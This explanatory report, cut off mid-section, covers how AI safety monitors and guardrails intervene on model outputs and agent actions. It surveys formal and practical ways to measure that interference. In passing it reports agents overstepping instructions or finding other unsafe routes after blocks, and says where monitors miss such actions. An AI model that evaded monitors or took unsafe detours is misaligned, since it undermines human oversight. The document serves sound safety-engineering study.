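# Measuring How Much a Safety Monitor Interferes with AI Outputs

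## What a monitor can do to an output, and what there is to measure

A safety monitor, which engineers also call a guard or guardrail, is a software component that checks what an AI system is about to say or do and can change it before it takes effect. Companies that offer large language models (programs that write text in reply to a request) often put a monitor between the model and the user. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, runs both the user's prompt and the model's reply through separate classification models, and can act on what they detect. Monitors prevent harm, but they also cut answers short, replace them, delay them, and sometimes hold back text that was fine. Designers want a monitor to interfere as little as possible while still doing its job. To check whether it does, they need to measure interference, and there are several ways to do so.

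*SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, identifies three points at which a monitor can work. The monitor can check the request before the model receives it, act while the model is writing, or check the finished text. If the model is an agent, meaning that it also uses tools such as a command line or a database, the monitor can check each proposed action before the tool carries it out. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, separates systems that report violations without interfering from systems that step in, and notes that the literature calls both "runtime monitoring".

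The draft output is what the model produced before the monitor acted, and the delivered output is what the user or tool receives afterwards. An intervention is any case in which the monitor makes the two differ.

### One draft, several deliveries

The same draft can fail the same check and be handled very differently, depending on which intervention the developer has chosen. Guardrails AI makes software for checking model outputs, and its *OnFail Actions* gives the example of a model that answers "damn you!" and fails a check for toxic language. Under "fix", the software delivers "you!". Under "refrain", it delivers nothing. Under "reask", it returns the draft to the model with an error message that names the problem. Under "noop" (no operation), it delivers "damn you!" and logs the failure.

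A longer draft shows more of the differences. In this invented example, someone asks an assistant about a common painkiller, and the model drafts a 120-word answer. Words 1 to 48 explain what the drug treats and how it works. Words 49 to 60 form one sentence that gives a dangerous dose: "Adults may take twelve tablets at once if the pain is severe." Words 61 to 120 give sound, important advice on which medicines to avoid alongside the painkiller, the signs of an overdose, and when to call a doctor.

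Truncation stops an answer partway and delivers only what came before. It suits services that stream text to the reader as the model writes it, because the monitor can act before the answer is finished. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that labels a growing answer safe, uncertain or unsafe and attaches structured evidence. The service can use that evidence to decide whether to stop the model, replace the rest of the answer with a refusal, or let the model continue with general safety information only. The position of the cut matters, because a monitor that can recognise the bad dose only from the complete sentence acts at word 60. By then the reader has already seen the dose, unless the service holds text back.

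Blocking withholds the whole output, with or without a message. OpenAI shows users the line "This content can't be shown" when content fails an additional safety check. An application can also turn a truncation into a block by discarding the partial answer. Anthropic recommends this in *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for developers who build on the Claude models, for refusals that arrive after part of the answer has been sent.

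Redaction removes the offending part of an output and leaves the rest. Amazon's cloud service can replace personal details with tags such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, but it offers masking only for sensitive information. For other harmful content, the only intervention it offers is blocking. A monitor also has to repair text before releasing it. Of the corrective actions listed in Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, logging a failure and raising an error work on streamed text, but fixing, filtering and reasking do not.

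Rewriting replaces the offending text with new text. It is a partial repair, like redaction, if it changes only the sentence that breaks the policy, but it can also change the entire text. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) scores each draft from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions, including safety, privacy and reliability. A separate, safety-tuned model then uses that feedback to rewrite any failing draft, for up to three rounds. Because this model works on the whole answer, it may change sound passages along with the faulty one.

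In regeneration with feedback, the original model tries again after receiving a note on what went wrong. Verma and colleagues also test this, along with plain block-and-retry, in which the model tries again without an explanation. In both cases the user typically sees only the last attempt, after a longer wait.

Fallback hands the request to a different model, usually a less capable one. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to its next-most-capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and promised to tell users each time. Its reason was that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal from Fable. The same classifier decision can produce different outputs depending on whether the answer is streamed. If the first model declines partway through a streamed answer, the second continues from the partial text,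 so the reader gets text from both models. Without streaming, the service drops the partial text and the second model starts over.

A monitor can deny a tool call when the AI it checks is an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a denial goes back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and escalates to the human. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* similarly advises developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to deny anything outside the approved scope and to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them. In the medicine example, suppose the assistant can also set reminders on the user's phone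 and proposes one for twelve tablets.

| Intervention | What the user receives | Draft words left untouched |
|---|---|---|
| None | The full answer, dangerous dose included | 120 |
| Truncation before word 49 | What the drug treats and how it works, then nothing | 48 |
| Blocking | At most a notice that the answer is unavailable | 0 |
| Redaction | The answer with a gap or a tag where the dose stood | 108 |
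| Rewriting of the one sentence | The full answer, now with "Adults should take no more than the dose printed on the packet" | 108 |
| Regeneration with feedback | A new answer from the same model, with a safe dose if the retry succeeds | No fixed number |
| Fallback | An answer from another model, or the first 48 words with another model's continuation | 0 or 48 |
| Denial of a tool call | No reminder for twelve tablets; perhaps a corrected one | Does not apply |

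Truncation removes 60 of the 108 harmless words, and in this draft those 60 are the warnings. A reader who already has a packet of the tablets at home may be worse off without the warnings. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) argue more generally in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that withholding permitted information can keep people from recognising a danger or finding a remedy, so we cannot assume that cautious blocking is harmless.

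### What "how intrusive?" runs together

Someone who asks how intrusive a monitor is may be asking any of five questions, and the medicine example is enough to show how they differ.

One thing to measure is how often the monitor acts. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate depends on which cases are measured. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, one of the standard tests that outside evaluators use. The rate also depends on what counts as acting. After a fallback, Anthropic can send later turns of the same conversation to the substitute model for about an hour, so one flagged message may change several answers that no classifier flagged.

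How much text the monitor changes is a separate question. Redaction removes 12 of the 120 words, and blocking removes all of them. Researchers often measure these changes by edit distance, the minimum number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The smallest repair by that measure would be to change one word, "twelve", to "two", which would help only if "two" is correct.

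A monitor can also affect how well an output serves the user's task, and this effect need not match the share of words removed. The redacted answer keeps nine tenths of its words, but it gives a user who asked "How many can I take?" none of what they wanted, while a user who asked which medicines to avoid loses nothing. A monitor can also improve task performance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a case in which simple checks on an agent's tool calls raised the share of tasks it completed, because the blocked actions would have silently corrupted the database and left the task unrecoverable.

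A monitor can noticeably inconvenience a user without changing the text. When OpenAI runs an additional check on a request about cybersecurity or biology, the answer may arrive intact but late. The user may get the option of retrying on a faster, less capable model. After many such requests, the checks can temporarily apply to everything the account sends to certain models, whatever the subject. Comparing the draft with the delivered text would show zero interference in all these cases. Conversely, a user who reads the smoothly rewritten medicine answer experiences no identifiable inconvenience and doesn't know that anything happened.

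The last question is what a monitor hides from the people who oversee the system. If the monitor corrects the dose and nobody keeps the draft, a developer who reads a thousand delivered answers will conclude that the model is reliable about doses. Logs help. Guardrails AI records each failed check in a history, and Anthropic's usage record lists every attempt at a request, including the declined one. But those records go to whoever runs the application. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

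### Interference compared with what

All five questions are about a difference from a baseline. The natural baseline is what the user would have received without the monitor, which may not be a good answer. In the medicine example, it contains the dangerous dose, so a monitor that left it unchanged would have failed.

Sometimes the baseline is easy to get. AWS offers a "detect" mode in which the guardrail records what it found but takes no action, so a developer can read in full the answers it would have blocked. The "noop" setting in Guardrails AI's software works similarly. The baseline is harder to get when the monitor acts on the request, because the model never writes a draft and someone has to rerun it without the monitor to find out what it would have said. Some safeguards leave no separate draft even in principle. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*,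 quotes Fable 5's launch documentation on safeguards that alter the prompt or steer the model's internal workings, so that the restricted answer is the only one the model produces.

The baseline may also be another safeguard. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve commands and file changes, and users accepted 93% of those prompts. Auto mode's full pipeline blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, measured on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, and the agent usually has to retry only once after a wrongful block. This adds a little friction compared with having no checks, but much less than a stream of approval prompts. Judgments about safety also depend on the baseline. The pipeline missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and Anthropic writes that whether this is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against".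 It is a substantial improvement for someone who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step back for someone who checked every action carefully.

Any measure of interference needs to be paired with a measure of harm prevented, because a monitor that never acts gets a perfect score on every measure of interference. Amer and colleagues note that a guard can let nothing forbidden through by blocking everything, and can avoid withholding anything permitted by passing everything. The theory of runtime enforcement calls the corresponding requirements soundness, meaning that every output the monitor delivers satisfies the policy, and transparency, meaning that the monitor does not change outputs that already satisfy it.

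A monitor can interrupt people less and still protect them more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where researchers had replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the result may overstate auto mode's advantage. Still, the approval prompts protected people less than auto mode in this test, and interrupted them far more over a long session.

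To combine safety and usefulness in a single score, Dantas and colleagues favour the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly and without breaking the safety rule. It reveals failures that a count of blocked actions would miss. In a study they review, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Only that study supports this result so far. However, the score counts all failures equally. In the medicine question, an answer that the monitor blocked outright counts the same as one that told the user to take twelve tablets.

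## Formal definitions of minimal interference

The terms soundness and transparency come from runtime enforcement, a branch of computer security concerned with monitors that can intervene in a running program. Researchers in this field represent an execution as a finite sequence of actions, such as opening a file, reading it, and sending a message. A property is a test that each sequence either passes or fails. The monitor sits between the program and the machine. It reads the actions the program attempts and outputs its own sequence, which is all the outside world sees.

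### From halting a program to editing it

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider asked which properties a monitor could enforce if it could only stop the program. Schneider's monitor checks each action before it happens and halts the program if that action would break the property, so its output is the longest acceptable beginning of what the program was going to do. This works for "safety properties", where nothing the program does later can undo a violation, such as reading a forbidden file. It doesn't work for a rule such as "every opened file is eventually closed", because halting the program just after it opens a file leaves the file open, and halting it just before also stops every program that would have closed the file.

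*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) extended this work by treating the monitor as an editor of the action sequence. It models monitors as automata, abstract machines that move between states according to fixed rules. A truncation automaton, like Schneider's monitor, can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions and let the program continue, while an insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions. An edit automaton can halt the program, drop actions and add them.

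Let σ be the sequence the program attempts, σ′ the sequence the monitor puts out, and P(σ) the statement that σ satisfies the property. Ligatti and colleagues then require:

- **Soundness:** P(σ′) holds, whatever σ was.
- **Transparency:** if P(σ) holds, then σ′ ≅ σ.

The sign ≅ means that two sequences are equivalent, and whoever models the system must define which sequences are equivalent. On some systems, for example, closing a file twice has the same effect as closing it once. If the property accepts a sequence, it must also accept every equivalent one.

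A monitor that blocks everything is sound here too, because Ligatti and colleagues assume that the empty sequence satisfies every property. They call soundness without a guarantee of transparency "conservative" enforcement, and soundness with transparency "effective" enforcement. They also define "precise" enforcement, in which the monitor must let each action of a valid sequence through before it processes the next one.

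Effective enforcement differs from precise enforcement in allowing delay. A chat service that holds back a harmless reply until a classifier has read all of it, then shows it unchanged, enforces its policy effectively but not precisely. Ligatti and colleagues recommend precise enforcement when a delay would change what the application does, as it usually would in interactive programs that need the result of one action before taking the next.

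### The gap: sequences that break the rule

Transparency protects only sequences that already satisfy the property. If a sequence violates it, the monitor may replace the whole sequence with any valid one, however unrelated. Taleb, Hallé and Khoury give an example in *A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime*. The property is that every opened file is eventually closed, and a program opens and closes several files properly but never closes the last one. A sensible monitor would add the missing "close", or delete the last "open" and any reads and writes that followed it. But transparency also permits a monitor to delete the work on all the files that the program handled correctly, or to add events unrelated to the program.

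Even among sensible repairs, the definition gives no reason to prefer one over another. In another of their examples, a program that has read a secret file may not send anything over the network unless it logs the send first. The program reads the file and sends a message without logging it. Suppose it then closes the file.

| Repair | Resulting sequence | Actions inserted or deleted |
|---|---|---|
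| Halt before the send | read | 2 |
| Suppress the send | read, close | 1 |
| Suppress the read | send, close | 1 |
| Insert a log entry | read, log, send, close | 1 |

All four results satisfy the policy. Counting the changes rules out halting but leaves the other three repairs tied, although they differ a great deal in practice. If the monitor suppresses the send, the recipient gets no message. If it suppresses the read, the program sends the message without having read the file, and the message may not contain what the recipient needed.

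### Restricting, ranking and pricing repairs

Several researchers have tried to close this gap, and Taleb and colleagues survey their proposals. Bielova and Massacci limited what a monitor may do to an invalid sequence. Some of their monitors may delay actions but never insert any, or may release delayed actions only as a complete block. Others must output an initial part of the original sequence. Such limits exclude absurd repairs but also useful ones. For example, a monitor that may not insert actions can never add the missing "close".

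Khoury and Tawbi instead ranked the possible sequences and required the monitor to choose a result that ranks higher than the original. Their ranking is independent of the policy, so the same policy can be combined with different definitions of a good repair. Suppose a policy requires every program to eventually release any resource it takes, and the monitor enforces this by taking the resource back and giving it to another user. The ranking might favour sharing the resource evenly or keeping it in constant use.

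Drábik, Martinelli and Morisset assigned a cost to each action the monitor takes and looked for the lowest-cost result, for both valid and invalid sequences. Taleb and colleagues object that a fixed cost per action is too rigid, because the value of a repair can depend on the situation.

Their own design splits the monitor into three stages. The first generates every modified sequence the monitor can produce, the second discards those that violate the policy, and the third scores the rest and picks the highest-scoring one. A gate outputs the original sequence unless it violates the policy, in which case the gate outputs the repaired version. Because the stages are separate, an engineer can change the ranking without changing the policy. The simplest ranking subtracts a point for every inserted or deleted action.

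Their museum example shows how the choice of repair depends on the ranking. No child may enter while there is no guard inside, and the monitor can either turn the child away or call in a guard. A museum that wants as many visitors as possible will call the guard, while one that wants to save on salaries will turn the child away. Counting changes doesn't favor either repair, since each is one change. If three children arrive in a row, though, calling one guard is one change and turning them all away is three. A monitor that has to decide when the first child arrives can't take the other two into account. Taleb and colleagues therefore treat "optimal" as relative to the choices available when the monitor must produce an output. Waiting can lead to a better repair, but it delays the output.

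Taleb and colleagues also tighten the definition of a correction. Under classical transparency, a monitor may keep altering the sequence forever after it detects one violation. They require the monitor to replace the faulty segment with one that restores compliance, and then return control to the program until the next violation. Anthropic's fallback from Claude Fable 5 would not meet this standard, because it can continue through later, harmless turns of the conversation.

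### Counting modifications

Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties*, put a number on how intrusive a monitor is. Their modification count, mc(m, t), takes a monitor m and a recorded run t, replays the run with the monitor attached, and adds up points as follows:

- If the next action goes through unchanged, add 0.
- If the monitor changes or hides the next action, add 1.
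- If the monitor adds an action of its own, add 1.
- If the monitored system can do nothing further, add the number of actions left in the run and stop.

Aceto and colleagues try the count on a server that takes requests, answers them and logs each exchange. After a request, the server may not accept another on the same channel until it has answered, and it may answer only once before it writes the log entry. They score five monitors on a run with five visible actions: request 1, request 2, an answer, the same answer again, and a log entry. The early second request and the repeated answer each break the rule. The scores leave out the run's one silent internal step.

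| What the monitor does | Modification count |
|---|---|
| Blocks request 1, so that the server never gets started | 5 |
| Accepts request 1, blocks request 2 and leaves the server waiting | 4 |
| Redirects the requests and answers to another channel | 4 |
| Answers and logs one extra request itself, then steps aside | 3 |
| Blocks request 2 but gives the server a default value in its place, then hides the repeated answer | 2 |

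The monitor that leaves the server waiting only blocks request 2, but the server cannot continue without some input, so the answers and the log entry never happen either. Aceto and colleagues count all of these against the monitor, reasoning that by blocking the input it also blocks, and so modifies, every later action. If they counted only the block itself, this monitor would score 1, which is better than the monitor that keeps the server running. Because they count the later actions too, a monitor that only blocks or hides single actions and lets the rest continue can never score worse than one that halts at the same point.

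The same rule applies to the answer about the painkiller if we treat each word as an action. The penalty is 12 points for redacting the dangerous sentence and 72 for cutting the answer off before it, because the cutoff also removes the 60 words of sound advice that follow.

The count does not measure whether a monitor enforces the rule. The monitor with a score of 3 deals with one extra request and then stops intervening, so both violations in the original run go through. Aceto and colleagues therefore call a monitor optimal only if it enforces the property and no other enforcing monitor with the same or fewer powers gets a lower count on any run. They limit the comparison this way because a monitor with more powers will often be able to repair a run with less interference.

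Even so, an optimal monitor may not exist. After a system takes an input on one channel, one of their rules forbids it from taking its next input on any other. To keep the system running, the monitor must be able to supply a default value on each of the infinitely many forbidden channels. They therefore prove a weaker result. For systems that use a fixed, finite list of channels, their method automatically builds a monitor with the lowest possible count among monitors that can only disable actions.

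### Shields for learning agents

A closely related definition comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) attach a "shield" to the agent that forbids an action only if it could endanger safety. They build the shield in advance from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment, by treating the task as a game in which, each round, the environment determines what the agent observes and the agent's side chooses an action. The winning region, W, contains every state from which the agent's side can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does.

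Let δ(g, l, a) be the next state of the game if the current state is g, the observation is l and the agent takes action a. A shield placed after the agent then follows this formula:

- shield(g, l, a) = a, if δ(g, l, a) is in W;
- shield(g, l, a) = a′, if it is not, where a′ is some action for which δ(g, l, a′) is in W.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the idea more compactly. If π(s) is the action that the agent chooses in state s, ∇(s) is the set of actions that the shield permits there, and π∇(s) is the action that the shielded agent takes, then

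π(s) ∈ ∇(s) ⇒ π∇(s) = π(s).

The shield leaves every permitted action unchanged, which is transparency for single actions. This requirement is weak by itself, since a shield could permit almost nothing and still satisfy it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove the stronger result that no shield with the same safety guarantee could permit more than theirs does.

One of their examples is a water tank with a capacity of 100 litres, which must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, while up to 1 litre flows out. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds. The shield prevents the agent from opening it when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100, which the rule forbids. Outflow might well keep the level below 100, but this isn't guaranteed.

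The proof of minimal interference uses this uncertainty. If the shield forbids an action, the rough model allows some way for the environment to force a violation after that action. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment in which everything the model allows has some chance of happening. This environment is consistent with the model and with everything the shield has observed so far, and the forbidden action would carry a risk of violation there whatever the agent did next. Any shield that guarantees safety in every environment consistent with the model must therefore forbid the action too.

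So the shield is minimal relative to what its designers know about the environment, and a vaguer model generally leads to more interventions. The result also covers only when the shield acts, not which action it substitutes. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the substitute a′ as "arbitrary but fixed", so a minimally interfering shield can replace an unsafe action with a safe but pointless one. To reduce this problem, they suggest that the agent submit a ranked list of actions and the shield take the first safe one.

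Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, compares shields by the situations in which they might interfere. Let h be the history up to and including the latest observation, π(a | h) the probability that the agent chooses action a after that history, and S(h, a) the action that the shield S lets through. The interference set is

J(S, π) = { h : there is an action a with π(a | h) > 0 and S(h, a) ≠ a }.

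A shield is "minimally correct" if it always enforces the rule and if, for every agent, its interference set is a subset of that of every other shield that enforces the rule. Such a shield therefore never interferes with an agent that would have obeyed the rule anyway. Any two minimally correct shields also interfere with exactly the same actions, though they may substitute different ones.

Cano Córdoba points out that a minimally correct shield may not exist. One example is the rule that the agent must choose action A at least once. A shield that enforces this rule must force A at some step, which interferes with an agent that would have chosen A one step later. Cano Córdoba proves that this problem does not arise for safety rules in games where the agent sees the full state. A second weakness is that the definition treats every interference as equally important, so the thesis proposes numerical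 costs.

Comparing sets this way also leaves many pairs of monitors unranked. If one monitor wrongly blocks some chemistry answers and another wrongly blocks some medical ones, neither set contains the other, so the definition does not rank them.

### Which parts carry over to language models

All of these definitions need an exact rule, or at least a model for calculating risks. This is realistic for some policies on AI agents, such as "never delete files outside the project folder", because a program can check each proposed command against the rule before the command runs. But nobody can write down the set of answers that satisfy "never give dangerous medical advice", and whether a given answer does may depend on facts that are not in the text, such as the strength of the tablets or what else the reader is taking.

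Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They note that a monitor may be unable to enforce a policy that depends on outside facts it can't access, and that it can't insert data it has no way to produce, such as a password. Similarly, a monitor without access to the correct dose can delete "twelve" but can't supply the right number.

Equivalence is also hard to define for text. An engineer can easily test whether a monitor delivered an acceptable answer word for word, but has to judge whether a reworded answer still means the same thing. A developer who claims that a monitor is transparent should therefore say whether they tested for identical wording or for the same meaning.

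#### The checker makes mistakes

Monitors for language models often use a classifier in place of the exact test P. A monitor that passes everything its classifier accepts is perfectly transparent with respect to the classifier, even if it blocks harmless answers that the classifier wrongly rejects. With respect to the policy itself, soundness and transparency are matters of degree. If someone has judged which outputs were acceptable, we can measure how often the monitor changes an acceptable output and how often it delivers an unacceptable one. Anthropic's two error rates for Claude Code's auto mode are measures of this kind. Wrongly blocked actions are failures of transparency, and unacceptable actions that the monitor allows are failures of soundness.

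Work on shields has begun to deal with uncertain checks. Brorholt and colleagues propose a shield that estimates from experience how likely each action is to lead to a violation within a set number of steps, and normally permits actions whose risk stays within a limit. Some of the estimates are ranges, so the designer must choose which end to use. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. The ranges narrow as the agent gathers data. But Brorholt and colleagues assume a finite set of states and a known map of which states can follow which, and nobody has such a map for conversations.

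An unreliable checker also makes it risky to look for the smallest repair. Suppose a monitor generates many edited versions of the painkiller answer, keeps those that its classifier accepts, and delivers the one with the fewest changes. Deleting the word "twelve" leaves "Adults may take tablets at once if the pain is severe." A classifier that mainly detects explicit overdoses might accept this version, and the monitor would then deliver it instead of a more careful rewrite that changes more words. With an exact test, the smallest repair that passed would be safe by definition, but with a classifier, preferring small changes favours versions close to the original fault. The more versions the monitor tries, the more likely it is to find one that the classifier wrongly accepts.

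#### The draft is sampled

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a harmless draft one time and a harmful one the next. Transparency still works well as a definition because it applies to each draft separately, requiring the monitor to pass any acceptable draft unchanged.

Interference sets cope badly. They contain every situation in which the agent might do something that the shield would change, and a model that samples from its full range of possible words gives every string some tiny probability. Nearly every conversation would belong to the set. A more useful quantity is the probability that the monitor intervenes on a request x:

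I(x) = Σ π(y | x) · [M(y) ≠ y]

The sum runs over all possible drafts y. π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y in reply to x, M(y) is what the monitor delivers, and the bracket equals 1 if the monitor changed the draft and 0 otherwise. The average of I(x) over a stated set of requests is the expected intervention rate for that set.

The modification count is hard to apply because it replays a fixed run, in which later outputs stay the same however the monitor has changed the inputs. When a monitor cuts off an answer as the model writes it, the rest of the draft may never exist, so nobody can count the words the monitor removed unless the developer lets the model finish out of the user's sight. The count is even harder to apply to agents, because an agent that tries another route after a denial takes actions it would not have taken without the monitor.

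#### What remains

The proofs of minimality do not apply here, but engineers can still use much of the design. They can build the gate from Taleb and colleagues' pipeline and guarantee that any draft the classifier accepts reaches the user unchanged. RAIL Guard has such a gate, since it rewrites only the drafts that fail its checks. A monitor that sent every answer through a rewriting model would not have one.

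The definition has the same gap here. Showing that a monitor leaves acceptable drafts alone does not show how it treats the others, so a claim of minimal interference must also specify how repairs are ranked. In the painkiller answer, deleting the dangerous sentence takes 12 changes. Replacing it with "Adults should take no more than the dose printed on the packet" takes at least 18 insertions and deletions, even if the monitor reuses the three words that the sentences share. A ranking by number of changes therefore puts the deletion first, although the replacement would be better for a user who asked how many tablets to take.

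## Measuring how much the text changed

Whether deleting or replacing the dangerous sentence is the smaller repair depends on what counts as one edit. The totals of 12 for deletion and 18 for replacement allowed only insertions and deletions. Levenshtein distance, the best-known edit distance, also counts substituting one word for another as a single edit. By that measure, deletion still takes 12 edits but replacement takes 10, so replacement becomes the smaller repair.

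### Counting edits

A program can find the Levenshtein distance d(x, y) between two texts x and y by filling in a table. Suppose the draft x is "take twelve tablets now" and the monitor delivers y, "take two tablets". Each cell in the table holds the distance between the draft up to that row and the delivered text up to that column.

| | (nothing) | take | two | tablets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(nothing)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
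| **take** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **twelve** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **tablets** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **now** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The first row and column count words. For every other cell, the program takes the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1 (a deletion), the cell to the left plus 1 (an insertion), and the cell diagonally up and to the left, plus 1 if the two words differ (a substitution) or plus 0 if they match. The bottom right cell gives the answer of 2 edits, which are substituting "two" for "twelve" and deleting "now".

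Two edits are a lot in a four-word text and very little in a long one, so researchers usually divide by the length of the longer text:

D(x, y) = d(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|)

The result ranges from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with nothing in common. It depends on whether edits are counted in words, characters or the word fragments that language models process. Changing "twelve" to "two" is one edit if counted in words and four if counted in characters, so a published distance is hard to interpret unless the unit is given.

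This example applies the measure by word to the 120-word painkiller answer. The five-word correction reads "Adults should take two tablets at most, even when pain is severe", assuming two is the right dose. For the paraphrase, another model fixes the dose and rewords everything else at about the same length.

| What the monitor delivers | Edits | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|
| A 15-word refusal that shares no words with the draft | 120 | 1.00 |
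| A full paraphrase with the dose corrected | about 100 | about 0.83 |
| The first 48 words only | 72 | 0.60 |
| The answer without the dangerous sentence | 12 | 0.10 |
| The answer with five words corrected | 5 | 0.04 |

For truncation and deletion, these totals match the modification count. The refusal takes 15 substitutions and 105 deletions. An empty reply would also take 120 edits, so a refusal that includes an explanation scores no better on this measure than an empty reply.

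The paraphrase scores much closer to the refusal than to the five-word correction, even though it keeps almost all of what the reader needs and the refusal keeps none of it. If a monitor mistakenly deletes the "not" from "do not take this with blood thinners" later in the answer, that single edit gives a distance of only about 0.01, but it is worse than any change in the table. Moving a sound sentence to a better place can count as twice its length in edits, even though every word is kept.

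### Comparing meaning instead of words

One alternative is embedding similarity. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar content get similar lists. If we treat two lists u and v as arrows, the cosine of the angle between them measures how alike they are:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way. A good paraphrase of the painkiller answer should score well above a refusal. This measure therefore helps with one of the failures of edit distance, but it does little to detect the missing "not".

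*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces this failure to the usual definition of similarity, which rests mainly on topic. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" count as similar because both are about the colour of a horse. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about grant funding, one with "may" and the other with "may very well", had a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the score to 0.98.

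Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a working system that compares an instruction with its rewrite and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The system missed all 56 rewrites that broke the meaning. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. Changed quantities were among the errors the system handled worst, so this method is poorly suited to checking corrected doses.

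People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it faithfully by changing nearly all the words. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the best two of nine embedding set-ups ranked the paraphrase as more similar to the original roughly 80 to 90% of the time. So embeddings carry some information about meaning, but a fixed similarity cutoff applied to ordinary text mostly detects changes in wording. The test sets were small and had a single annotator, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

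Entailment is a stricter comparison. An entailment model estimates whether one text must be true if another is. Running it in both directions tests whether the monitor added anything (the draft should entail the delivered text) and whether it removed anything (the delivered text should entail the draft). Deleting the dangerous sentence passes the test for additions but fails the test for removals. The five-word correction fails both because it replaces one dose with another.

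This distinction is useful, but every successful correction fails at least one of the tests, so judging the whole answer can't separate good repairs from bad ones. An evaluator has to set the faulty passage aside and test the rest. The entailment models are also unreliable. The one Frias tried ranked faithful rewrites above broken ones 83% of the time on one set of examples, but only 53% on a separately written set, where guessing would give 50%.

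### Counting the claims that survive

A finer method splits the draft into separate claims and checks each one against the delivered text. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) does this for rewritten Wikipedia articles. If C is the set of claims in the original and s(c, y) scores whether the rewrite y supports claim c, then

retention = (1 / |C|) · Σ s(c, y)

where the sum runs over all claims in C. For a safety monitor, C should leave out the claims that the monitor is supposed to remove. Say the painkiller answer makes nine sound claims, four before the dangerous sentence and five after it. The refusal then retains none of them and truncation retains four. The deletion, the five-word correction and a good paraphrase all retain nine. Losing the "not" costs one claim out of nine, which is still too lenient for a dangerous error but much better than one edit in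 120.

A yes-or-no score for whether a claim survived misses claims that survive in a weaker form. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts each claim as kept, strengthened, weakened, limited to the tested settings, retracted or dropped. The researchers asked twelve models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6-astra weakened or limited 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or limited 12% and retracted 0.4%. When asked only to polish the text, GPT-6-astra retracted almost nothing.

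These rates don't measure whether the changes were bad. Two PhD students checked GPT-6-astra's retractions against the full papers and found that most corrected overstatements. The labels are more reliable in aggregate than individually. Two other automatic trackers also showed GPT-6-astra retracting the most, but their results matched less closely on which claims it retracted.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a claim-level audit of a system that checks medical answers against cardiology guidelines and rewrites the claims it refutes. Of 59 audited claims that were false, the system corrected 38, narrowed 8, and did new damage to 4. In another 15 cases, it wrongly refuted a correct claim and rewrote it into an error. Edit distance would give these 15 rewrites scores similar to those of successful corrections of the same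 size.

Claims also differ in importance. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) handles this with a separate comparison program for each of 52 kinds of document. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, then weights them at 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g does not change it. General-purpose measures, including a judgement by GPT 5.4, explained at most 25% of the variation in these scores. The approach needs documents with a predictable structure, so it suits an agent's tool calls better than free-form medical advice.

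### Asking a judge

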